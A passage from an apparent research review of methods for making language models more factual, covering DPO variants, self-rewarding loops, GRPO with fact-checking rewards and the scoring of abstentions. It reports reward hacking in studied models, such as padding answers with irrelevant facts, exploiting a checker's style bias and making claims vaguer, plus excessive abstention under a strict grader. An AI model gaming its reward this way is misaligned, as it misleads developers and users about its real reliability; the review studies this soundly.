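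On a small sample of questions, GPT-4 rated the Wikipedia version as less conversational than the supervised model 78% of the time for Llama 1 and 66% for Llama 2. Some biographies listed accurate facts out of chronological order. The tests also covered only 7-billion-parameter models and two narrow tasks. FLAME later addressed this limit by adding general prompts.

Llama-1-7B produced all the candidate answers and confidence scores, even those used to train Llama 2. Llama 2's preference pairs therefore reflected what a different model had learned, which in theory should weaken DPO's advantage over imitation. The results for Llama 2 were still at least as good as those for Llama 1, perhaps because the two models had learned similar facts about famous people.

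### FactAlign: labelling single sentences

A preference pair treats an answer as a block, so training also lowers the probability of the true sentences in the worse answer. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FactAlign*, label single sentences instead. They build on Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), an alternative to DPO that needs only a label for each answer, desirable or undesirable, and no partner to compare it with. Training raises the log-ratio of desirable text above a baseline z, which is the model's average drift from its starting point, and pushes that of undesirable text below it:

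- Desirable text: maximise σ(β(log-ratio − z))
- Undesirable text: maximise σ(β(z − log-ratio))

FactAlign applies this rule at two levels. An answer is desirable if its F1@100, the score that combines precision with the number of supported claims up to 100, exceeds 0.75. A sentence is desirable only if Wikipedia supports every claim in it. The method treats each sentence as a continuation of the prompt and the sentences before it. The sentence-level loss counts twice as much as the answer-level loss. GPT-3.5 extracts and checks the claims. The model goes through three rounds of training and writes answers to about 1,100 new prompts for each, which puts the method between offline and on-policy training.

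The table shows Huang and Chen's results for long answers to questions about specific objects, people or events. The numbers of unsupported claims are calculated from their averages. MT-Bench tests general helpfulness, with GPT-4 scoring answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Unsupported claims per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 67 → 135 | 77.4% → 79.6% | about 15 → 28 | 4.4 → 5.7 |
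| Phi-3 Mini | 82 → 107 | 74.4% → 78.3% | about 21 → 23 | 6.6 → 6.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 122 → 133 | 71.9% → 78.5% | about 34 → 29 | 7.4 → 7.4 |

Precision rose for every model and helpfulness did not fall. But Gemma's answers doubled in length, and each contained nearly twice as many unsupported claims. Its F1@100 rose from 62 to 87 mainly because it wrote more, though this was partly because the prompts requested as much detail as possible. Only the Llama 3 version was an improvement for readers who want few errors in total, not just a low proportion of them. Huang and Chen found that developers can trade precision against recall by changing the share of training labels based on each.

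Huang and Chen also trained Gemma for one round on different parts of the data. Precision was 78.4% with all the data and 73.3% without the sentence labels. Training only on general preference data, which nobody had ranked specifically for factuality, still raised F1@100 by seven points, and they suggest that general preferences may encode some factuality. But precision fell from 77.4% to 69.9%, so the score rose because the answers contained more claims, not more reliable ones.

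Training on the factuality data alone worked worst. Precision dropped to 65.7% and the model often repeated itself, so the method seems to depend on the general data, which Amatya and colleagues left out in their unsuccessful retraining. Compared with training on general data alone, training on both raised F1@100 by seven points on topics included in training, but only four on new topics.

### Two weak judges for summaries

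Checking claims one by one takes a lot of resources, and simpler measures of faithfulness are unreliable. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, combined two simpler measures. The first compares the meanings of sentences in the summary and the source, and the second estimates whether the source implies the summary. A language model wrote two similar summaries of each document, and the pair went into the training set only if both measures scored the same one higher. This removed 27% to 37% of the pairs, and the model was then trained on the rest with DPO.

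To test the results, Ye and colleagues used AlignScore, a third measure that had played no part in training. On one-sentence summaries of news articles, the AlignScore of BART, an older and much smaller model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6. Newer models had less room to improve, and the score rose only from 86.1 to 88.7 for Llama 3.2 and from 82.5 to 83.2 for a small DeepSeek reasoning model. Training with just one of the other two measures sometimes made the newer models worse.

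Two comparisons are relevant to the choice of ranking rule. RLHF on people's overall preferences lowered AlignScore for all three models Ye and colleagues tested on summaries of Reddit posts, by 11.8 points for BART, 8.1 for GPT-J and 1.2 for Llama 3.2. An earlier method lowered Llama 3.2's score by five or six points on both sets. That method assumes that the model's most careful way of choosing words always yields the more faithful summary, and it includes no check of this.

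A ChatGPT model that compared overall quality preferred the more faithful summaries to the RLHF summaries only 39–43% of the time, and to the starting models' summaries 39–51% of the time. Its reasons mostly concerned detail, because the trained models had left out specifics they might have got wrong. Ye and colleagues consider some of those details unnecessary, but such omissions could matter in other uses.

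### Preference pairs during pre-training

The methods so far choose among answers that a model already gives fairly often. *PretrainRL* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tries to strengthen facts that the model hardly ever produces. Liu, Lv and colleagues argue that common facts crowd out rare ones. If the training text mentions one brand's red shoes a thousand times for each mention of another brand's blue shoes, a model may learn to answer "red" whatever the brand.

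PretrainRL therefore pairs the true answer to a question with popular false ones. To find these, the researchers have the model list its 50 most probable answers to each of a sample of questions of the same type, such as questions about capitals, and collect the 20 that appear most often. They then draw five false answers at random from these 20 for each training question. The training loss adds the DPO loss to the ordinary next-token loss on the true answer. Liu, Lv and colleagues apply this during continued pre-training, before the model learns to follow instructions, because they expect its knowledge to be easier to change then. The table shows accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure subjects.

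| Model | Before training | DPO loss only | Next-token loss only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.1% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.3% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.7% | 15.7% | 13.4% | 50.2% |

DPO on its own made every model less accurate here. When the true answer starts with a tiny probability, training can widen the gap between the true and false answers by making the false one less likely, and some other false answer may take its place. The next-token loss fixes this by directly raising the probability of the true answer. On a second set of questions, however, DPO alone raised the accuracy of all three models.

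The large gains probably show how well the models memorised answers they had seen, because Liu, Lv and colleagues trained on about 13,000 PopQA questions, repeated three times, and describe no separate test set. Memorisation would be useful to a developer with a list of facts to add, but the scores are weak evidence of how the models would answer questions outside that list. One of their examples of buried knowledge also looks weak. "Yungay Province" ranked 29th among a model's answers to "What is Yungay the capital of?", but a model could reach that answer by repeating a word from the question.

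PretrainRL covers only short answers, so its drawbacks appear in other abilities rather than in length or detail. For Qwen3 4B, accuracy fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on a set of hard reasoning tasks and from 83.6% to 81.0% on school mathematics, but rose from 14.5% to 17.2% on harder mathematics. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning, which the researchers ran for comparison, did far more damage, reducing the school mathematics score to 0.5%.

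## Trials of self-rewarding: models that grade their own answers

Human raters often can't check facts, and automatic fact-checkers usually need reference texts. Self-rewarding can work without either, because the model itself picks the better answer in each preference pair. This is cheap, and the model's judgments can improve as it trains, but nothing outside the model corrects its mistakes.

### The loop and what it improved

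Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, began by fine-tuning Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer. Each round of the loop then has five steps:

1. A language model writes new prompts, imitating existing ones.
2. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of 5, following a judging prompt. It does this three times and the scores are averages.
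4. The answers with the highest and lowest scores form a preference pair, unless all the scores tie.
5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the new model starts the next round.

In the main experiments a separate, fixed model wrote the prompts. The table shows the results of two rounds. In AlpacaEval 2, a model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 compares its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

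| Measure | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.78 | 7.01 | 7.25 |
| Agreement with people's rankings, as a judge | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Natural Questions accuracy | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |
| MMLU accuracy | 69.3% | 69.3% | 69.4% |
| Answer length, compared with the start | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

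The judging prompt covers relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It has no separate criterion for truth, so a clear, expert-sounding answer with invented details could get full marks. The higher win rates are therefore weak evidence of factuality, and some of the gain may come from answer length. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points on Natural Questions, the most direct test of factual recall in the table. Part of that fall may reflect a change in answer style, since MMLU scores barely changed. FLAME later used this loop as its baseline.

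### Judging claims instead of whole answers

Self-rewarding adds no facts, so it can make a model more factual only if the model judges claims better than it writes them. This is plausible because a model in the middle of a biography has to name some town as the birthplace, but a direct question about that town may bring out knowledge that the model failed to use.

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this on multiple-choice questions. Llama 2 7B answered them in two ways. In one, it picked an option directly. In the other, it judged whether each option was true, and the option with the highest probability of "true" counted as its choice. Judging each option raised accuracy from 54% to 65% on common-sense questions, but lowered it slightly on MMLU (from 44.8% to 43.3%) and on medical exam questions (from 30.7% to 29.7%). On TruthfulQA, which covers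 popular misconceptions, the model rated a correct answer above an incorrect one only 51% of the time, barely better than chance.

They therefore trained the judge. The model answered about 82,000 questions from Wikipedia and a collection of multiple-choice tasks, and a small language model compared its answers with the answer keys. The judge then learned to label the correct answers true and the others false. This raised the TruthfulQA score from 51% to 59% and accuracy on MMLU to 49.9%.

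They then trained the answering model much as in FactTune's confidence version, but scored each answer by the average probability the judge assigned to its claims being true, rather than by the consistency of the model's replies. The table shows the results with and without training the judge.

| Model | Judge | True answers, TruthfulQA | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts per biography | FActScore |
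|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | No self-alignment | 30.4% | 7.7 | 16.9 | 30.7 |
| | Untrained | 42.9% | 6.2 | 13.2 | 31.3 |
| | Trained | 47.4% | 8.5 | 13.5 | 38.3 |
| Llama 2 7B | No self-alignment | 50.4% | 8.8 | 12.7 | 40.5 |
| | Untrained | 44.5% | 8.5 | 11.2 | 42.7 |
| | Trained | 55.1% | 12.1 | 14.4 | 46.5 |

With the untrained judge, the biographies hardly improved, and Llama 2 became less truthful on TruthfulQA. Results were much better with the trained judge, though Llama 2's biographies then contained more errors in total because they were longer. Neither test relied on the model's own judge, so the gains hold up under an outside check. But Zhang and colleagues overstate the case when they describe the method as needing no external knowledge, because most of the judge's value came from answer keys.

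### Learning when to hold back

Averaging the scores of claims gives no reason to say more, and no way to compare an answer with an abstention. Piché, Milios and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection*, used a different score:

utility = true claims − λ × false claims, where λ = ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the target accuracy, and abstaining scores 0. The score applies the threshold rule for guessing to a whole answer. At a target of 50%, λ is 1, so an answer with eight true claims and three false ones scores 5. At a target of 80%, λ is 4 and the same answer scores −4, so the model should abstain.

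The model can't count how many of its claims are true, so it estimates the number. It writes 16 answers and rates, from 0 to 100, how well each claim agrees with sentences from its other answers. Claims rated above the target go into the prompt for the next 16 answers, and after three batches the researchers add an abstention to the collection. They then train the model on the results, using DPO and other methods. The tests covered people and historical events from Wikipedia, many of them obscure. A larger model, Llama 2 70B, checked the claims against the relevant articles. The table shows results for DPO with a 50% target. The claim counts are calculated from the reported averages, and declined questions count as zero claims.

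| Model and task | Questions declined | True claims per question | False claims per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 1% → 52% | 6.2 → 5.4 | 7.3 → 0.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, events | 0% → 16% | 5.3 → 8.5 | 9.3 → 5.1 |
| Mistral 7B, biographies | 1% → 73% | 4.1 → 2.4 | 9.2 → 0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, events | 0% → 53% | 4.0 → 3.3 | 9.2 → 1.6 |

Measured by claims, this is a very good trade for Llama 2. The model declined half the biographies but lost only about an eighth of its true claims, while Mistral lost far more. Llama 2 presumably had few true claims to make about the people it declined to describe.

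The claims also became vaguer. The original Mistral model dated the "Battle of Delaware Bay" to May 1652 and placed it in the Anglo-Dutch Wars, while the trained model wrote only that British and American forces fought it during the Revolutionary War. A vague claim is more likely to be true and to agree with other samples, so it tends to score higher. This may also explain why Llama 2 seldom declined to describe invented events after DPO, although it always declined after supervised fine-tuning on the best answers. Piché and colleagues suspect that DPO over-optimised the score by making claims less detailed.

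### Judging with documents in view

A model can also judge its own answers without relying on its memory. In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) had the model split its answer into claims, compare each one with retrieved Wikipedia passages, and rate how informative it was. Correct claims received a reward and wrong or unverifiable ones a penalty, both larger for more informative claims. A second reward for informative sentences discouraged very short answers and refusals. Reinforcement learning applied these rewards at the point in the text where each claim or sentence appeared.

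Training on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA raised the average FActScore on three test sets from 63.9 to 68.6 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 63.8 to 66.8 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A much larger Qwen model checked the answers, so these gains also held under an outside judge. On biographies, Llama's errors fell from 12.5 to 11.0 per answer with almost no loss of correct facts. Qwen 2.5 7B's errors fell from 23.1 to 15.5 per answer, but it also gave 3.4 fewer correct facts per answer, and the share of prompts it answered fell from 73% to 59%.

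Using the current model as the judge, rather than a frozen copy of the starting model, added 1.1 points for Llama and nothing for Qwen. The choice of judge had more effect on detail. Llama's biographies contained 17.3 correct facts when Llama judged itself, but 6.8 when Qwen was the judge. Most of the benefit probably comes from the documents, which let the judge check facts by reading. Wen, Lou and colleagues warn that a model that verifies its own work might approve its own errors.

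### When the model is confidently wrong

Suppose a model is asked 20 times for a composer's birthplace. A reward for consistency favours the right town if the model names it 8 times and spreads its other 12 answers over ten towns. But if the model names the same wrong town 18 times, the reward favours that town, and the next round of training starts from a model even more likely to repeat that answer.

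Scattered grading errors do surprisingly little harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, describes a case in which the model's most common answer to each problem served as the answer key. Only 37% of these keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were correct, because a wrong answer rarely matched a wrong key and so received no reward, as it should. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found that such training can even correct the model's answers to problems on which its most common answer was wrong, but argues that it should fail when many errors agree, as with widely held misconceptions.

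Models often repeat the same factual error when sampled again. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), 68% of post-trained models' confident errors were rigid, meaning that repeated sampling produced the same invented name. A consistency score or a second opinion from the same model is unlikely to catch these errors.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted a false belief in a small Qwen model by fine-tuning it to read "at most 5" as "fewer than 5". The model then wrote programming tasks, ran its own programs to get the answer key, and trained on those of its solutions that matched the key. After three rounds, it gave the right answer on at most 3% of test samples. When a copy of the model without the false belief wrote the programs for the key, the figure was between 23% and 58%. The first result is almost true by construction, as Chauhan and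 colleagues point out, but it shows that running code is not enough to correct a false belief when the model with that belief writes the code.

A correct answer key did not always help either. The model had also been taught to count "the k-th smallest" from zero, and it made this mistake on nearly every attempt. It therefore produced almost no correct solutions to learn from, and in one run the false belief barely changed over six rounds. A self-rewarding model has the same limitation, because it can only choose among answers it writes.

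A model can learn false statements from its own reasoning even when an answer key determines the reward. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, trained six open models to reason in writing and rewarded them only for the final answer. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to correct answers, then turned each into a multiple-choice question. The models' tendency to choose the false statement rose by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.2 points for false statements from questions outside the training set. The effect was just as strong for statements that the model had retracted in the same reasoning. The models also became 7.2 points less likely to abstain when asked about these falsehoods. Multiple-choice tests may overstate how often a model would write such a statement unprompted, but the probability of writing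 it rose too. A self-rewarding loop also lacks the answer key, so it has even less to prevent this.

### Demanding agreement between rounds or judges

Two methods try to make the loop's own judgements more reliable. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, compare the judge with its predecessor. Their models have about 7 or 8 billion weights and handle judging prompts badly, so the researchers use the reward implied by DPO, which is how much more probable an answer has become since the start of training. The current model and the one from the previous round each rank five answers to every prompt. Let C be the share of answer pairs that both put in the same order, averaged over all prompts. The loss is then

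C × DPO loss for the chosen pair + (1 − C) × DPO loss for the same pair reversed

If the models agree on eight of the ten possible pairs, C is 0.8 and the chosen order gets four times the weight of its reverse. If C is 0.5, the two orders get equal weight and the model learns no preference. The table shows average accuracy on five sets of science, common-sense and school mathematics questions.

| Model | Method | Before the loop | After one round | After two rounds |
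|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Plain loop | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| | CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| | Outside reward model | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Llama 2 | Plain loop | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| | CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| | Outside reward model | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

CREAM prevented Llama 2's collapse but added only about one point to its starting accuracy. The outside reward model, which also had answer keys for the training questions, added ten points. With Llama 3, the stronger model, CREAM ended slightly ahead of the outside reward model.

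*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways a model can judge its own answers, with a judging prompt and with the reward implied by DPO. In the plain self-rewarding loop, the two methods disagreed on about half of all answer pairs, the rate expected by chance. The paper's method, SCIR, penalises such disagreement and trains only on pairs where both methods favour the same answer. Over three rounds, it raised Mistral 7B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.8% to 24.9%. The plain loop ended at 10.7%, and training with an outside reward model reached 15.9%.

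With a stronger starting model, the plain loop raised the unadjusted win rate from 16.1% to 28.4%, but the length-adjusted rate only from 23.5% to 24.0%. SCIR raised the adjusted rate to 35.0% but left MMLU scores flat. Neither SCIR nor CREAM was tested for factuality in open-ended answers. Both methods filter out inconsistent judgements, but a false claim that the model consistently rates as true will pass both judges and persist from round to round.

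Correcting such a belief takes outside information, though perhaps not much. *Checking the Checkers* reports that, in one set of mathematics experiments, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but not when they labelled the same number at random. Methods that only stabilised the loop delayed the collapse but did not prevent it.

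## Trials of reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward

Unlike self-rewarding, reinforcement learning with a fact-checking reward uses an outside check. An automatic checker compares each answer with retrieved documents or an answer key, and the result serves as the reward in place of the human preferences used in RLHF. Training remains on-policy. The developers of these methods report large gains, but Amatya and colleagues found little or no improvement when they repeated the training for three of the methods.

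### Hallucination after reasoning training

Much of this work responds to a problem with reasoning models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) compared such models with ordinary ones on three tests of truthfulness. The table shows the percentage of truthful or correct answers.

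| Ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0 → 45.2 | 70.6 → 51.8 | 59.1 → 51.1 |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0 → 62.4 | 62.6 → 70.2 | 53.1 → 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B → R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 36.7 → 6.9 | 38.4 → 11.6 | 32.0 → 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → R1-distilled Llama 8B | 26.4 → 8.8 | 36.7 → 14.6 | 12.2 → 4.6 |

The largest falls are poor evidence about reinforcement learning, because the distilled models learned by imitating R1's written reasoning. Some of their scores are also suspiciously low. In HaluEval, the model chooses which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 11.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable choice. The DeepSeek pair is better evidence of harm, but OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests, so reasoning training does not always make a model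 less truthful.

Reasoning models also did worse on long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026), which measured precision with VeriScore on six sets of prompts. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 55.0% and the reasoning model R1 44.7%, while Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 51.4% and the reasoning model QwQ 32B 38.3%. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on the cause. One study found that supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning can reduce hallucination, whereas either step alone tends to increase it. Li and Ng found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after supervised fine-tuning.

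Li and Ng offer a theoretical explanation. If a model answers correctly with probability p and only correct answers earn a reward, the standard deviation of its updates is √((1 − p)/p) times their average size. This ratio is 1 when p is 50% but about 10 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is very noisy. To find the rare correct answers, the model also has to keep trying varied ones, many of them false. If it always gives the same wrong answer, it never earns a reward, so training doesn't correct it.

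This better explains why an error might survive training than why new errors would appear. Li and Ng provide a more direct clue about new errors. They manually checked 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of the errors to false steps in R1's reasoning. A reward based only on the final answer does not penalise such steps when the answer is correct.

### How group-relative optimisation works

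Most of the methods use an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, often four or eight. The checker scores them, and the algorithm works out how much better or worse each one is than the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then raises the probability of every token in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of every token in answers with a negative one. The algorithm limits how much a single update can gain from changing any token's probability. Most versions also keep the KL penalty from RLHF. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves memory and computation.

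Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a group contains one correct answer, one abstention and two wrong answers. The average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.83. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.5, the abstention 0.3 and each wrong answer −0.9, so the model becomes slightly more likely to abstain on this question. In a group with three correct answers and one abstention, the abstention has an advantage of −1.7. Training therefore makes abstaining more likely when wrong answers outnumber correct ones and less likely in the reverse case, and nobody has to label which questions the model can answer. If every answer in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the prompt provides no training signal.

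### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reason before giving long factual answers. With S supported claims out of T in total, their reward is

S/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + S) + μ × (1 if the answer beats the original model's, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and a badly formatted answer gets −1. The original Llama model judges whether the new answer is better than its own. Llama 4 generated 7,000 training prompts, 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning and 4,000 for reinforcement learning. VeriScore normally takes about two minutes to check an answer, but the researchers cut this to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

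The researchers scored the trained models' answers with the original VeriScore and had GPT-4o compare them with the untrained model's answers. The table shows averages over the same six sets of prompts. All the GRPO models went through supervised fine-tuning first.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
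| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO: precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO: precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| GRPO: all three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| GRPO: all three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the main reported result, rewarding precision and relevance, with no separate reward for detail, reduced hallucination by 23.1 points and increased detail by 23%. Unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Amatya and colleagues point out that the precision term itself slightly favours longer answers. At 70% precision, an answer with ten claims scores 0.64 and one with forty scores 0.68.

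Rewarding precision and detail but not relevance produced the highest precision and the lowest win rate. This is reward hacking. In early experiments by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, the model was asked who Leon Wildes is and replied that he is an immigration attorney, then added a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The relevance term counters such padding, but the padding returned when the researchers gave detail more weight. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also protects answer quality, with separate rewards for general quality and format and a penalty for excessive length.

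GRPO beat DPO mostly on helpfulness, since their precision was almost the same (68.1% and 67.8%). But the DPO pairs ranked answers only by precision, so it is fairer to compare DPO with GRPO trained on precision alone. That GRPO model had a win rate of 43.5%, compared with 37.8% for DPO and 54.4% for GRPO with the relevance term. About a third of the gap between 37.8% and 54.4% therefore came from the change of training method, and the rest from the added reward. VeriScore was used for both the reward and the test, although with different models checking the claims, and no people checked them.

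### Paying only for answers without errors

A model rewarded for the share of its claims that are correct can raise its score by padding its answers. If an answer has eight true claims and two false ones, adding ten trivial truths raises its score from 0.8 to 0.9. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, avoid this with a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). An answer scores 1 if the checker finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved text, and 0 otherwise. The answer in the example would score 0 with or without the padding.

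The training prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and up to ten web pages were collected for each prompt in advance. During training, Qwen3 32B checks each answer as a whole, not claim by claim, against the eight most relevant passages. The table compares this reward with other ways of training Qwen3 8B. The long answers cover biographies and other real-world subjects, and the skill tests cover instruction following, knowledge, reasoning and coding.

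| Training | Wrong claims, long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval | Average of ten skill tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 61.2 |
| GRPO, general quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 60.6 |
| GRPO, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 59.6 |
| GRPO, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 62.2 |

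In biographies, the number of claims per answer fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after), so nearly all the claims the model dropped were wrong. Training on a language model's ratings of general quality made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the quality rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

The comparison with VeriScore is less fair than it looks because the VeriScore reward had no relevance term. In the trials by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, adding one raised the win rate by 11 points. Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training early if any skill score fell by more than 10%, so they chose the final model partly with the same tests they used to show that it kept its skills. The VeriScore model lost 23% of its AlpacaEval score, so this rule evidently did not prevent large losses in every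 run.

An all-or-nothing reward also encourages short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has a 60% chance of being free of errors, while one with thirty claims has only a 21% chance. The KL penalty counters this by keeping the model close to its original style. In one comparison, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers when the penalty's weight was 0.001, but not when it was 0.003.

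A binary reward can still be hacked. Chen, Asai and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for any answer with a VeriScore above 0.5, and the quality of the answers still fell. Two graded rewards had similar problems. When the reward was the share of claims that the documents did not contradict, the model learned to add less relevant facts. When it was a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker, the model learned to exploit the checker's bias towards certain styles.

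*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar reward but dropped the KL penalty. A long answer earned 1 if the reference text supported every claim and 0 otherwise, minus up to 0.2 for bad formatting and up to 0.2 for giving little information. On LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, Qwen3 4B's precision rose from 89.9% to 97.3%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 22.6 to 14.7 despite the penalty for giving little information. On average, each answer lost about six supported claims and two unsupported ones.

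The tradeoff was much better on biographies. Precision rose from 28.7% to 75.7%, and the number of supported claims per prompt rose from about 4.8 to 6.1, even though the model declined to answer roughly 30% of the prompts. The drawbacks of such a strict reward seem greatest where the model was already fairly reliable.

### Setting the value of an abstention

For short answers, the rewards differ mainly in how they score "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives it 0 points, halfway between the scores for a correct and a wrong answer. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) gives it 1 point, compared with 2 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *KnowRL* also adds 1 point for correct formatting, subtracts 1 for incorrect formatting, and adds up to 1 for accurate reasoning. The table applies the threshold formula from the theory to the answer points only.

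| Reward | Correct | Abstention | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Wang, Yang and colleagues | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 10% |
| TruthRL | 1 | 0 | −1 | 50% |
| KnowRL | 2 | 1 | −1 | 67% |
| Binary RAR | 1 | 1 | 0 | Never |

Binary RAR always gives an abstention the full reward because it contradicts nothing, so only the KL penalty discourages the model from abstaining on every question. In practice, the penalty was enough to prevent this. After training, Qwen3 8B declined 55% of PopQA questions. Its wrong answers fell from 71% to 27% of all questions, while its correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. When told to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the knowledge.

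Wei, Yang and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table shows average results for Llama 3.1 8B. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which the target answer is "I don't know" for any question the model got wrong in all 256 attempts.

| Training | With retrieval: correct | With retrieval: wrong | Without retrieval: correct | Without retrieval: wrong |
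|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 32.1% | 53.1% |
| SFT on correct answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 24.8% | 75.2% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 19.9% | 33.5% |
| GRPO, right or wrong | 52.2% | 47.7% | 36.7% | 63.3% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 31.0% | 20.5% |

With retrieval, TruthRL increased correct answers and greatly reduced wrong ones. Without retrieval, the model mostly replaced wrong answers with abstentions. The right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers, but the model trained with it hardly ever abstained. With retrieval, that model's rate of correct answers was about 8 points higher than TruthRL's, but its rate of wrong answers was 29 points higher.

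Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain more often, as the theory predicts. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 imply confidence thresholds for answering of 25%, 50% and 75%. On CRAG with retrieval, the share of abstentions rose from 15% to 24% to 34%, while wrong answers fell from 27% to 19% to 16% and correct ones from 58% to 57% to 51%. Wei, Yang and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the largest gap between correct and wrong answers, but that measure, like the neutral reward, gives abstentions no credit. For a user who values an abstention at half a correct answer, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would score slightly higher than the one trained with the neutral reward (51.6 to 49.2).

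The quality of the checker matters as much as the points awarded. When a simple rule replaced the language model that graded the answers, Llama declined to answer about 96% of CRAG questions and got the rest wrong. Presumably the rule rejected correct answers because of their wording, so answering rarely earned a reward. Theory predicts that a model in this position will get stuck declining questions.

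On-policy training did better than DPO in these trials. With retrieval, the DPO model still answered 51% of questions wrongly. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs cut this to 32% by the third round, but it rose to 43% in the fourth. The TruthRL model answered 19% wrongly. TruthRL's gains were smaller for stronger models. On CRAG, it cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 27.1% to 18.2% for Qwen 2.5 32B.

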